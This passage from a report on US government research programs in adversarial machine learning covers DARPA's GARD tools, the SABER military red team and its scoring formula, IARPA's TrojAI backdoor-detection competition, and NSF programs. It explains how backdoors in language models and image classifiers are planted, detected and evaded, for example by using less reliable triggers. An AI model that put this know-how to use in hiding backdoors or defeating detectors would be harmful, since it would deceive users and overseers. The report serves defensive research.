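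GARD's researchers answered the objection with three tutorials on adaptive attacks in the Armory repository, and the project's example files direct new users to one. In one tutorial, the tester writes a custom attack and names it in the configuration file in place of an ART attack. Another replaces the model's gradient with one that the tester supplies, which lets the tester apply the workaround from Athalye and colleagues to a defense such as JPEG compression. In the third, the tester attacks a substitute model, and Armory evaluates the real model on the resulting images. For defensive distillation, the substitute would be the same network with its scores divided by 100.

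This answers the objection as far as the software goes. Armory can run adaptive attacks repeatably, which improves on the loose scripts that researchers often publish. But finding someone to write the attacks is difficult. Draper looked to companies and government offices for testing, while many of the people who know how to break a new defense are academics. A T&E group without such a person will probably just run the supplied attacks and report the result.

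Draper seems to have understood this. When DARPA released the tools, he said that trust often comes from knowing that "a skilled evaluator with the right tools and data" has tested a system. He also compared GARD's openness with cryptography, where researchers publish their designs so that others can attack them. But passing a standard set of tests is not why cryptographers trust a cipher, and their field has had decades to develop experts in attacking ciphers.

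A fixed library is still useful for the more modest purpose of screening out bad defenses. If a defense fails against ordinary PGD, no expert needs to spend a week on it. Evaluators can use Armory to find these failures quickly, then leave the remaining defenses to people who know how to attack them.

### Who uses the tools

DARPA wanted to make ART "a definitive standard". The library attracted users beyond GARD, some of them before the program's research had begun. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019), for example, used ART and a rival library, Foolbox, for its experiments. Draper said that LF AI had made ART a "graduated" project in recognition of its activity and growing use. GARD contributed to this growth, but IBM had already built the library and attracted users to it.

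Armory's public following was much smaller. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, a page of statistics on the repository, lists 227 downloads in one month around mid-2025. It also lists 183 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-sharing site GitHub), 66 copies made by other developers and one other repository that depended on the software. Automated systems also download packages, so probably fewer than 227 people downloaded Armory that month.

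These figures understate Armory's use. By then its developers had stopped work on it and were using its front page to tell everyone outside GARD to switch to a successor, armory-library. The download counts also miss GARD's own teams, for whom Two Six had built Armory. Still, Armory does not seem to have had a broad community of contributors, since three accounts made more than half of its 2,030 recorded changes. One of the few people who reported problems was a user named ShengYun-Peng, evidently the first author of *Robust Principles*. This strengthens the case that the Georgia Tech group behind that paper was working with GARD.

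At least one later project, a benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, made substantial use of the self-study repository, but Carlini had helped write the course, so the reuse was not fully independent. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, also listed all four resources on its website for military testers. The listing is weak evidence that anyone ran a test, but Draper had intended Armory for these testers.

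## How GARD ended and what the Pentagon funded next

DARPA planned for GARD to last 48 months, and it ended roughly on schedule. Teams began work around early 2020, which put the planned end around early 2024. According to DefenseScoop, DARPA told Congress that it would wind down the program and pass the results to other parts of the Defense Department in fiscal 2024, which ended that September. DARPA requested no money for GARD after that fiscal year.

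DARPA does not seem to have canceled GARD. If it had, it would probably have stopped paying after one of the reviews that closed each phase, or dropped the program from a budget that was supposed to include it. Neither seems to have happened, although DARPA may have quietly let individual teams go along the way. DARPA was not retreating from AI either, since the 2025 budget request that left out GARD included an additional $310 million for AI Forward, its initiative on trustworthy AI.

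DARPA programs normally end like this. In a public interview on March 27, 2024, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Turek said that DARPA sometimes pays to create a research community in a field the military needs (CSIS transcript, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024). He said it does so to fill a particular gap, and he thought it unlikely that DARPA would simply seed a field with money as NSF might. He did not discuss how such a community should support itself after the program ends.

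For a professor, a scheduled end is better than a cancellation mainly because it gives warning. Goldstein's group at Maryland knew from the start that its award would last four years, but a doctoral student who joined in the third year would still have needed other money to finish the degree.

### The handover to the Pentagon's AI office

In the same interview, Turek said DARPA had given "some of those tools and capabilities" to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon created in 2022 to spread AI through the department. He expected the department to customize them for its needs. He did not name the tools or mention any military system using a GARD defense.

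At least two pieces of software based on GARD's tools reached CDAO's testers through the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a CDAO program that provides software for test and evaluation.

One of them, armory-library, replaced Armory. Two Six had released a version of it by October 2023 and last updated the original Armory repository in January 2024. According to Two Six Labs' *armory-library*, DARPA's GARD contract and an Army contract for JATIC both supported the new software. The Army contract's number dates it to fiscal 2023, so the handover was under way well before DARPA's funding ended.

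The original Armory was a complete testing environment, with containers, datasets and ready-made tests. Armory-library is a Python library that engineers call from their own programs. This makes it easier to install, but engineers have to build their own tests, starting from examples that Two Six publishes separately.

The new version, armory-library, also specializes in evasion, whereas GARD dealt with both evasion and poisoning. Two Six listed poisoning among its plans for future releases. Armory-library therefore does not seem to include the poisoning tests with "perfect" and "random" filters, which were some of the most careful in GARD.

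Few people outside Two Six seem to use armory-library. It had 61 downloads in one month around September 2025, about a quarter as many as the abandoned original had in a month earlier that year. Three people made all 73 changes recorded over a year, and Two Six's developers appear to have filed nearly all the issues. In March 2026 the latest change was about eight months old. It is more likely that the developers had run out of money or moved on to other work than that they considered the software finished, because the poisoning tests were missing.

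ART was in a stronger position because the Linux Foundation already hosted it. IBM left it there and built a smaller package for the Pentagon on top of it, which IBM describes in *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)*. HEART gives Defense Department testers a selection of ART's methods. According to *Introduction to HEART*, the selection covers three dimensions: whether an attack could work in the physical world, what kind of change it makes, and how much access to the model it requires.

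IBM also added a graphical interface for people who write little code and made HEART follow MAITE, a set of shared conventions that lets JATIC's tools work together. The installable package is only 33 kilobytes because HEART relies on ART for most of its functions. HEART had reached version 0.4.4 by May 2026.

Turek had talked mainly about defenses, but HEART's three modules contain attacks, wrappers for the models under test, and measurements. None of the modules is for defenses, although testers can still get those from ART. Armory-library can apply a few defenses, and its main example is JPEG compression, which GARD had used as a baseline to beat. GARD's testing tools therefore clearly reached the Pentagon, but traces of the defenses that the university teams built are much harder to find there.

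It is reasonable for a testing office to want testing tools, but it also needs people who know how to use them. In its 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems*, CDAO aimed to help testers without AI expertise reach an "80-90% solution". That may be good enough for checking a model's ordinary accuracy, but adaptive attacks usually require an expert.

CDAO has since lost some formal standing. It used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense and is now under the department's chief technology officer. Some analysts warned that the change could cause its work to be overlooked. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, argued that the change had helped CDAO work faster.

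JATIC probably continued after the change. HEART's documentation still directed users to the program in July 2026, though documentation often stays online after work stops. CDAO does not seem to have published JATIC's current budget or its plans beyond 2026.

The government may also be looking for a newer testing system. In March 2026, defense and intelligence agencies asked companies to propose one that could run on unclassified, classified and disconnected networks, according to DefenseScoop (2026). They wanted its tests to have "gaming resistance", so that a model could not easily score well without having the ability being tested. ExecutiveGov reports that the project is called Mystic Depot and is meant to evaluate newly released AI models on benchmarks for particular missions. It is unclear whether the system would replace JATIC's tools or run alongside them.

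### A red team for military AI

DARPA's next program on attacks against AI was Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA announced it in *Future Program* (2025) on January 29, 2025, and published the formal call, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), on March 12.

The "Robustness" in SABER's name is slightly misleading, because the program pays for a red team, a group that plays the adversary to find a system's weaknesses. When prospective bidders asked about defenses, DARPA replied in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the program "is not interested in defense". The red team will share its findings with the people who run the systems it attacks, but making those systems more robust is outside the program.

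DARPA justified SABER by arguing that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they could see inside the model and control its input exactly. An enemy on a battlefield may have no access to the model, and weather, lighting and movement can spoil an attack. Laboratory results therefore put an upper limit on the harm, and nobody knew how close a real attack would come to it. MITRE's APRICOT photographs of printed patches had already given this view some support.

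Laboratory demonstrations can therefore overstate the risk, and GARD's scores could understate it. A commander deciding whether to use a system needs to know the risk in practice, which lies somewhere between the two. SABER is a sensible way to assess that risk, at least for the few systems it tests.

DARPA divided the work among three kinds of team:

- Research teams find or develop techniques for attacking AI systems. One of them combines everyone's techniques into a single toolkit. DARPA invited bids only for these teams.
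- Blue teams, drawn from existing DARPA and other government projects, supply the vehicles and drones and help with the experiments.
- A government team plans the exercises, uses the techniques against the blue teams' systems and measures the effects. Its members may come from national laboratories and from research centers that work closely with the government.

In SABER, the research teams and the government team together make up the red team, and the government team both carries out the attacks and evaluates how well they work. GARD separated builders from testers more strictly. The blue teams have a reason to challenge exaggerated results, but they have much less reason to complain if a weak first attempt by the red team makes its later improvement look large.

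SABER has a single 24-month phase. The dates below assume that it began on February 1, 2026, when its first known contracts started.

| Months | Work | Approximate dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Preparation | February to May 2026 |
| 5–13 | First exercise, against a self-driving ground vehicle | June 2026 to February 2027 |
| 14–22 | Second exercise, against a drone with rotors | March to November 2027 |
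| 23–24 | Final deliverables and closing meeting | December 2027 to January 2028 |

Each exercise includes four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first, the government team uses only existing techniques, which gives a baseline. The later ones add what the research teams have developed. The red team tries to reduce the ground vehicle's average speed and the drone's mission success rate.

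DARPA intends to vary how much information the red team has about each system, from full access to none. Comparing the results should show how much an attacker gains from stealing a model, which GARD's scores could not show for a complete military system.

### SABER's score

Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, presented its score to prospective bidders in March 2025:

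$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

R is the effectiveness of the red team. The other symbols are:

- P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. It runs from 0, when the attack stops the system completely, to 1, when the attack has no effect.
- T is the time the red team needs to prepare and deliver the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.
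- C is the cost of doing so, also on a scale from 0 to 1.
- θ<sub>P</sub>, θ<sub>T</sub> and θ<sub>C</sub> are weights that set the importance of performance, time and cost. They add up to 1.

The red team wants P, T and C to be low, which makes R high. DARPA planned to set the time and cost scales after the baseline experiment. It aimed for R to exceed the baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

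Suppose a vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 16 km/h under the baseline attack, so P is 0.8. Let T be 0.6 and C be 0.4, and give performance a weight of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. Then

$$R = \frac{1}{0.5(0.8) + 0.25(0.6) + 0.25(0.4)} = \frac{1}{0.65} \approx 1.54$$

A 40% improvement means an R of about 2.15. If time and cost stay the same, the red team has to bring P down to about 0.43 by slowing the vehicle to 8.6 km/h. It could also reach the target by cutting the time and cost of the original attack by about three-quarters, without slowing the vehicle any further.

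Counting time and cost makes sense because an attack that takes months and a large budget may be less of a threat than a weaker one that a few soldiers can carry out in an afternoon. DARPA also meant the score to show a range of workable trade-offs instead of a single best attack.

However, the formula gives a high score to a red team that does nothing. Its P is 1 and its T and C are 0, so in this example its R is 1/0.5, or 2. That is 30% better than the baseline attack and enough to pass the target for the third experiment. No evaluator would accept this, but the formula also favors attacks with low T and C that achieve almost nothing. Giving performance more weight fixes the problem in this example. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the baseline attack scores 1.35 and doing nothing scores 1.25.

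For the drone, one table in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) lists the mission success rate without an attack and the mission failure rate under attack. Calculating P by dividing the second by the first would penalize better attacks. Suppose drones normally complete 80% of their missions. An attack that reduces this to 40% gives a failure rate of 60% and a P of 0.75, while a stronger attack that reduces it to 20% gives a failure rate of 80% and a P of 1. The formal call avoids this problem by dividing the success rate under attack by the success rate without one, which gives 0.5 and 0.25.

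SABER's targets are at least possible to reach, unlike some of GARD's, because R has no upper limit. They are also easier to reach from a poor baseline, so a 40% gain would show that the new techniques helped the red team but not how vulnerable the vehicle is. Judging the vehicle's vulnerability would require knowing P itself and how much access the red team had.

### What changed for universities

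SABER continued GARD's subject but offered university researchers very different terms.

| | GARD | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defenses and theory | Finding weaknesses in military systems |
| Length | 48 months in three phases | 24 months in one phase |
| New attacks | Not allowed | A main product |
| Military systems | Excluded | Tested in every experiment |
| Form of payment | Could include grants | Contract or "other transaction" only |
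| Publication | Mostly unrestricted | Only with DARPA's permission |
| Foreign organizations | Could apply | Excluded |

The organization leading a SABER team had to be American and able to store SECRET material. It needed at least three managers who were US citizens with SECRET clearances, and its principal investigator was also supposed to be a citizen with a clearance. Some universities have separate laboratories that meet these conditions, but ordinary computer science departments usually do not. DARPA also strongly discouraged bids from the research centers it would consider for the government team. A professor's most realistic way to take part was as a subcontractor to a company.

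DARPA said that under this arrangement, professors and students without US citizenship could take part if they were "U.S. persons", a category that includes permanent residents, and if the team kept them away from classified work. A doctoral student on an ordinary student visa does not qualify, so the rule would have excluded many of the students in American machine learning groups.

Students who do qualify face other difficulties. DARPA classed SABER as "non-fundamental research" and required researchers to get approval before submitting any paper. Doctoral students need to publish and eventually make their theses public, so they could lose years of work if approval were refused. The eight experiments also take 56 days in total, split between Seattle and West Point, New York, compared with roughly 12 to 16 days over two years for GARD's review meetings. Full participation in the experiments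 requires a clearance.

DARPA expected that teams could do much of the research between experiments without classified material. A student might therefore develop a general technique on public data and leave the military tests to others. That would still be a narrower opportunity than GARD offered. Levine and Feizi's certified defense, Montasser and colleagues' learning theorems, and SAC's method of removing patches would have been poor fits for SABER, because DARPA did not want defenses from the program and cared more about practical effect than proof.

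SABER also excludes language models. It deals with discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or interpret data such as camera images rather than generate text or pictures. Bastian explained the choice in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. He said industry was already testing language models but was not focused on "classic machine learning" in battlefield systems.

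DARPA's interest in fooling vision systems outlasted GARD, so it is hard to argue that funders simply lost interest in the older subject. But the agency was now paying for secret tests of particular machines, which few university groups could do. At least 16 months also passed between the end of GARD's last budget year and SABER's first known contracts, and a team whose GARD award ended in early 2024 would have waited nearly two years for them.

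SABER hires people to invent attacks and gives them months to adapt those attacks to a system, which GARD's testing did not do. Academics may never learn whether GARD's defenses would survive such attacks. The red team will test those defenses only if a blue team has built them into its vehicle or drone, and DARPA has not indicated that any has.

### Awards and results by late 2026

SABER started later than planned. DARPA extended the proposal deadline from May 6 to June 3, 2025 (*Deadline extended on project to determine vulnerability of military AI systems*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025). It had planned to begin the program in early November, but the first known contracts are dated February 1, 2026.

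| Recipient | Award |
|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $4,699,075 |
| BAE Systems | $3,888,370 |
| Kitware, with Scientific Systems Company | About $4 million |

The first figure comes from BidPulsar (2026), which tracks federal contracts, and the second from the official notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). Kitware (2026), a software research company, announced its own two-year contract in May and said it would lead work on attacks in the physical world. It is unclear which of these recipients, if any, is building the shared toolkit.

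The three awards total about $12.6 million, or $6.3 million a year. That is well below DARPA's fiscal 2020 request for GARD, but the request covered a whole program, while the SABER figure excludes the government team and any unannounced awards. More contracts could follow, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

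Many organizations wanted the work. HigherGov's page on the BAE contract, *HR001126CE030* (2026), lists 51 bids. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that the number of early proposals had surprised him, and people in universities had shown interest. DARPA had set no quota for universities, and all four organizations in the table are companies. Universities may be working under them, but HigherGov listed no subcontracts for BAE by around June 2026, and such records often appear late.

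If the schedule held, the red team had completed three of its four experiments on the ground vehicle by the end of November 2026, including the one with a 20% target. DARPA does not seem to have published a score from any of them. The experiments involve restricted or classified information and DARPA controls what the teams may release, so the lack of scores is not evidence of failure.

The government team is to write up its methods for other military testers. When bidders asked who would receive SABER's results, DARPA named the Pentagon's operational test office, the Army's office for simulation and training, and US Cyber Command. It said the list was incomplete. It did not mention CDAO, which had received GARD's tools a year earlier.

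## Other United States government programs

In February 2019, the month DARPA invited proposals for GARD, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, briefed prospective bidders on a program about backdoors. NSF had started funding a center on machine learning security four months earlier. A university group whose GARD funding ended in 2024 could try other federal sources, but most of them were also ending or funded different work.

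### TrojAI: inspecting a finished model

IARPA's Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) program was the closest counterpart to GARD. It addressed how an organization can tell whether a model trained by someone else contains a backdoor. The organization has the model's weights but not the training data, and it does not know what the trigger looks like. A defense such as Deep Partition Aggregation cannot be used here because it requires control over training.

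IARPA published its formal call in May 2019, and work began in 2020. In 2022 it added a second phase, which covered more kinds of model and introduced mitigation, or removing a backdoor from a model the owner wants to keep. The last test models date from December 2024. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes the whole effort. IARPA does not seem to have published what it spent.

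Arm, Peraton, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute led the four research teams, which included researchers from Purdue, Indiana, Boston University, UC San Diego and several other universities. As in GARD, people outside the teams tested the defenses. NIST ran the tests, with help from three other research centers.

A typical round of testing went like this:

1. NIST trained a few hundred models or more for one task and planted backdoors in about half of them.
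2. It published some of the models, with labels showing which had backdoors. IARPA links to these datasets from its program page.
3. Each team used them to build a detector, a program that takes in a model and gives the probability that it has a backdoor.
4. The team packed its detector into a container and sent it to NIST. A server with no internet connection ran the detector on a hidden set of test models, and NIST posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could try again about every 12 hours.
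5. NIST kept a third set of models, the holdout, to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated attempts.

Outsiders could enter too. TrojAI therefore left a public record of scores, which GARD did not.

| Kind of model | Dates of the model sets | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 to June 2024 | 6,790 |
| Smaller language models (sentiment, names, questions, summaries) | March 2021 to August 2023 | 6,882 |
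| Object detectors | August 2022 to February 2023 | 918 |
| Malware detectors and other security models | December 2022 to December 2024 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning agents | July 2023 to October 2024 | 1,912 |
| Large language models | April to October 2024 | 194 |

NIST made another 28,235 models that were either spares or too inaccurate to use. Accuracy mattered because a detector could easily mistake a badly trained model for a trojaned one. Adversarial examples caused a similar problem because a patch that fools a clean model looks much like a trigger. The testers therefore tried to make their models resistant to adversarial examples.

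The triggers became more varied over time. Early ones included colored shapes and photo filters. In one later experiment, a simulated robot learned to chase an obstacle instead of its target when other moving objects followed it or drove alongside.

### Two ways to find a backdoor

The teams settled on two main methods. The first, weight analysis, examines only the model's weights. The detector computes statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the largest value and the singular values of the weight matrix, and passes them to an ordinary classifier trained on labeled examples of clean and trojaned models. This is fast, but it needs example models similar to the suspect one, and it works less well on large models, which have more room to hide a backdoor.

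Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier f and a possible target class t, the detector looks for a small patch that makes the model assign class t to almost any image. A standard way to write this is

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta),\, t\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask m marks the pixels that the patch covers, δ is the pattern on the patch, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term is small when the model misclassifies the patched images. The second penalizes large patches, with weight λ. The detector repeats the search for every class. If most classes need a patch covering a fifth of the image and one needs only a tiny corner, that class is probably the attacker's target.

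Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, particularly for larger models. It takes far more computing time than weight analysis, and it can also find weak spots that nobody planted, which they call "natural trojans". For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow.

### How NIST scored the detectors

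At first, the main score was cross-entropy. If p is the detector's probability that a model has a backdoor, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if not, the loss for that model is

$$-\big[\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

and the score is the average over all models. Lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores ln 2, or 0.693. The pass mark for the first round was half of that, 0.3465.

This score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a detector gets 94 of 100 models right and is always 99.9% confident. Each of its six mistakes adds 6.9 to the total, so its average score is 0.415 and it fails. If it reports 95% confidence instead, each mistake adds only 3.0, and it passes easily with a score of 0.228, although it is no better at detecting backdoors. Teams noticed this and spent a good deal of time adjusting their probabilities.

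IARPA later made ROC-AUC the main measure. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures how well a detector separates the two kinds of model, which is what the program was meant to study. But it does not help a buyer with a single suspect model decide how high a score is too high.

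### Results from images to language

In the first round, which used image classifiers, a team called IceTorch scored 0.225 on the holdout models, with a ROC-AUC of 0.97, and Perspecta scored 0.281 (TrojAI, 2020, *TrojAI Round 1 Completion*). Both scores were well below the maximum passing score, within months of the program's start.

The next three rounds also used image classifiers, and NIST later ran each round's detectors on the models from the other two. Most detectors that did well in their own round did not do well in the others. The Arm and UC San Diego team did well on the third round but poorly on the second and fourth. SRI's detectors for the fourth round did poorly on the second and third. The best exception was the Perspecta team with Purdue and Rutgers, some of whose fourth-round detectors also did well on the second round and reasonably well on the third. All three rounds involved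 backdoors in image classifiers, so a detector that fails on another round is unlikely to work on a model from an unknown supplier. NIST warned on its leaderboard that the scores did not indicate a detector's general quality.

For the later rounds, the International Computer Science Institute reported these results for weight analysis:

| Round | Task | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 |
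| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 |
| 15 | Answering questions about text | 0.95 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning, second set | 0.95 |
| 17 | Malware detection, second set | 0.99 |
| 18 | Malware detection, third set | 0.72 |

The method did best mostly where the models were small. Some of the malware detectors had only a few layers. The method needed little computing time except for object detection, which took about 34 hours in total.

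TrojAI held its first language round in March 2021, two years before Meta released the LLaMA models that made research on large language models practical for the teams. The first round on large language models, in April 2024, used versions of Llama 2 that NIST had fine-tuned, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*.

Four teams scored a perfect 1.0 in that round, but the test set contained only 12 models. The round may also have been easier than a real inspection, because NIST could not afford to train large models from scratch and fine-tuned existing ones instead. A detector can compare a fine-tuned model with its original and look for odd changes.

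The triggers were also unusually reliable, since each had to work more than 95% of the time. The testers then tried the four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. An attacker who can try a trigger many times does not need one that always works. In round 15, less reliable triggers had lowered the typical detector's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05, so the weakness does not affect every kind of model equally.

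### Removing a backdoor

In the mitigation rounds, teams repaired models instead of judging them. NIST scored a repair by its "fidelity":

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

A is how often the trigger works, and C is the model's performance on ordinary inputs. For language models, C was the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A repair scores 1 if it disables the trigger completely without reducing performance. For clean models, the first factor is 1.

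SRI did well on image classifiers. Its method compares a network's internal activity on a new image with its activity on 300 reference images, then corrects activity that appears to be caused by a trigger. Reese and colleagues report the method's fidelity as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another, compared with 0.52 for pruning weights.

Results on language models were poor. The best entry on a December 2024 leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66% of the time in the models it repaired. That fidelity was not much better than the 0.43 a team would have scored by returning every model unchanged. The leaderboard averages imply that 12 of the 21 models had backdoors and 9 were clean, and an unchanged model would have scored 0 if it had a backdoor and 1 if it was clean.

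Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor without damaging the model is an unsolved problem, and they call large language models a "security crisis". One difficulty is the number of possible triggers. Llama 2 processes text as a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, so there are about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> possible triggers just five tokens long. A trigger can also be a topic, such as any question about computer science, in which case there is no fixed wording to reconstruct.

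TrojAI did not cover speech, reasoning models or AI agents, and its largest models had 9 billion parameters. These are serious gaps now that companies run agents built on far larger models. The program manager was more positive in AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, published before the program finished. The public datasets partly support the claim of massive impact, although Reese and colleagues had hoped that more outside researchers would take part. They also write that TrojAI seemed to be "ending too soon", and expect other DARPA and IARPA programs to continue the work.

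### DARPA's smaller and newer programs

While GARD was running, DARPA also funded a second, much narrower line of work on attacks, called Quantifying Ensemble Diversity for Robust Machine Learning (QED for RML). It was an "AI Exploration" topic, DARPA's format for short feasibility studies. DARPA released the call on July 1, probably in 2019, and set a July 30 deadline for proposals, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA issues machine learning funding opp*.

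An ensemble is a group of models that vote. Suppose an attack fools each of 15 classifiers 30% of the time. It fools a majority only about 5% of the time if the classifiers fail independently, but still 30% of the time if they all fail on the same inputs. Real ensembles fall between these extremes because adversarial examples often transfer between models. DARPA wanted a measure of ensemble diversity that could support a mathematical guarantee against whole classes of attack. It lists the work as complete but does not seem to have published the awards, their size or the results.

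DARPA's AI Quantified (AIQ) program came five years after GARD and had a different purpose. *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) called for mathematical guarantees about what generative AI can do. DARPA planned two 18-month phases, running from January 2025 to January 2028. One group of teams develops the mathematics and another tests it, and no organization can do both.

Language models were central to the program from the start. Every method must work on an open model such as Llama and on at least one other model, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion. For individual problems, a method succeeds if it predicts a model's test result to within 5%.

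That target is easier to interpret than GARD's DIBD, but it has little to do with attacks. A method succeeds if it predicts that a model will answer 88% of questions correctly and the true figure is 90%, even though the model might fail on every question that an attacker has reworded. DARPA wants guarantees that hold when someone rewords a question, but an ordinary rewording is much milder than one chosen to cause a failure.

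AIQ's total budget does not seem to be public. Kitware, which later won a SABER contract, announced in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that it had received $3.7 million to lead AIQ's testing. DARPA named mathematicians and statisticians as likely leaders of the program's theoretical teams. GARD's theorists could plausibly have joined those teams, but researchers who built defenses against adversarial patches would have had to change subject.

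### The National Science Foundation

NSF's largest single award in this field was a five-year, $9.98 million grant to the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. Penn State led the center, and the other members came from Stanford, Berkeley, UC San Diego, Virginia and Wisconsin. Divided equally among the seven named professors, the grant comes to about $285,000 each per year, more than twice the equivalent figure for Maryland's GARD award. The center was to study the security risks of machine learning and develop ways to measure and reduce them, but NSF set no numerical target like GARD's.

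The center's plans already included the abuse of models that generate fake content, according to Grantome, a database of grants, so it had some room to move into language models along with the field without requesting a new program. Penn State's share, $2,954,421, ran from October 2018 to September 2023. HigherGov's *End-to-end trustworthiness of machine-learning systems* lists the same project under a later award number. NSF often issues a new number when a researcher moves to another university, so this may be a transfer of remaining money rather than a renewal.

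NSF funded the center through Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC), its general program for cybersecurity research. In 2018, SaTC announced more than 225 new projects worth $78.2 million, according to UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. That averages less than $350,000 per project. The projects also covered cryptography, networks and privacy, so adversarial machine learning received only part of the total.

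SaTC is still open under a slightly different name, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace*. NSF updated the solicitation in October 2026 and expects to provide $60 million, with awards from $50,000 to $1.2 million. The next target date is January 25, 2027. Wayne State University's *NSF Releases Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace 2.0 Solicitation* reports that NSF's engineering directorate no longer takes part. A professor can still propose a project on adversarial examples, but the $1.2 million limit rules out another award as large as the Penn State center's.

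Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) seemed well suited to robustness researchers. NSF ran it with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with risks from advanced AI, and its partner foundation Good Ventures. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) budgeted $10 million a year for fiscal 2023 and 2024, to fund about nine awards each year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, a quarter of the planned total.

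NSF excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries" from SLES, so a group could not simply resubmit a GARD project there. SLES sought systems shown by proof or careful testing to stay safe in rare or unfamiliar conditions. GARD, by contrast, had excluded random noise. NSF may have left out adversaries because SaTC already covered them.

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of about $990,000 each. Most were about robots, self-driving vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning. Only two, one at Harvard and one at UCLA and Illinois, were mainly about generative AI. Two projects involved the same robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, as Mallon (2023) reported in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*. The program brought new money into AI safety, but little of it went to work on adversarial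 examples or language models.

SLES had only two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF has archived the call. It seems to have closed as planned, without a renewal.

Starting in April 2025, NSF terminated more than a thousand active grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation. The White House also asked Congress to cut the agency's fiscal 2026 budget by more than half, although Congress does not have to follow such a request. It is unclear how many robustness or safety projects lost funding. The SLES awards were more exposed to cuts than the center's original grant because many were still under way. GrantEngine, a grant-search site, lists one award from the partnership as running until July 2027, but one listing is weak evidence about the others.

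### AI Forge

In 2026 DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, a joint program that makes adversarial robustness a stated government priority again. The other two priorities are interpretability (making a model's behavior understandable to people) and AI control (keeping capable systems within limits that people can check). DARPA (2026) took all three from the administration's AI Action Plan and hopes AI companies will later invest in the same research.

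NSF describes the robustness goal of AI Forge as AI that is "resilient by design" when a thinking adversary attacks it. GARD had a similar goal in 2019, but AI Forge focuses on the systems that leading AI companies build. Universities join a forum and then compete for projects. Awards will be about $750,000 to $3 million for up to a year, according to Granted AI, a company that serves grant applicants.

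By August 2026 the forum had 129 member institutions but no open challenges or active projects, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. It had therefore not yet replaced any of the money universities lost when GARD and TrojAI ended.

| Program | Dates | Money | Purpose | Measure of success | Language models | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | 2019–2024 | Perhaps $63–85 million | Defenses, theory and tests | DFOM and DIBD | Text optional | Ended roughly on schedule |
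| TrojAI | 2020 to about 2025 | Not published | Finding and removing backdoors | Cross-entropy, ROC-AUC, fidelity | From 2021; large models from 2024 | Ended; final report published |
| QED for RML | Probably from 2019 | Not published | Theory of diverse ensembles | Formal guarantees sought | No sign of a move | Complete |
| AI Quantified | 2025–2028, planned | $3.7 million to Kitware; total not published | Predicting what models can do | Predictions within 5% | From the start | Due to be in second phase |
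| Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning | 2018–2023, perhaps longer | $9.98 million | Security of machine learning | No numerical target | Generative models in original plan | Original Penn State award over |
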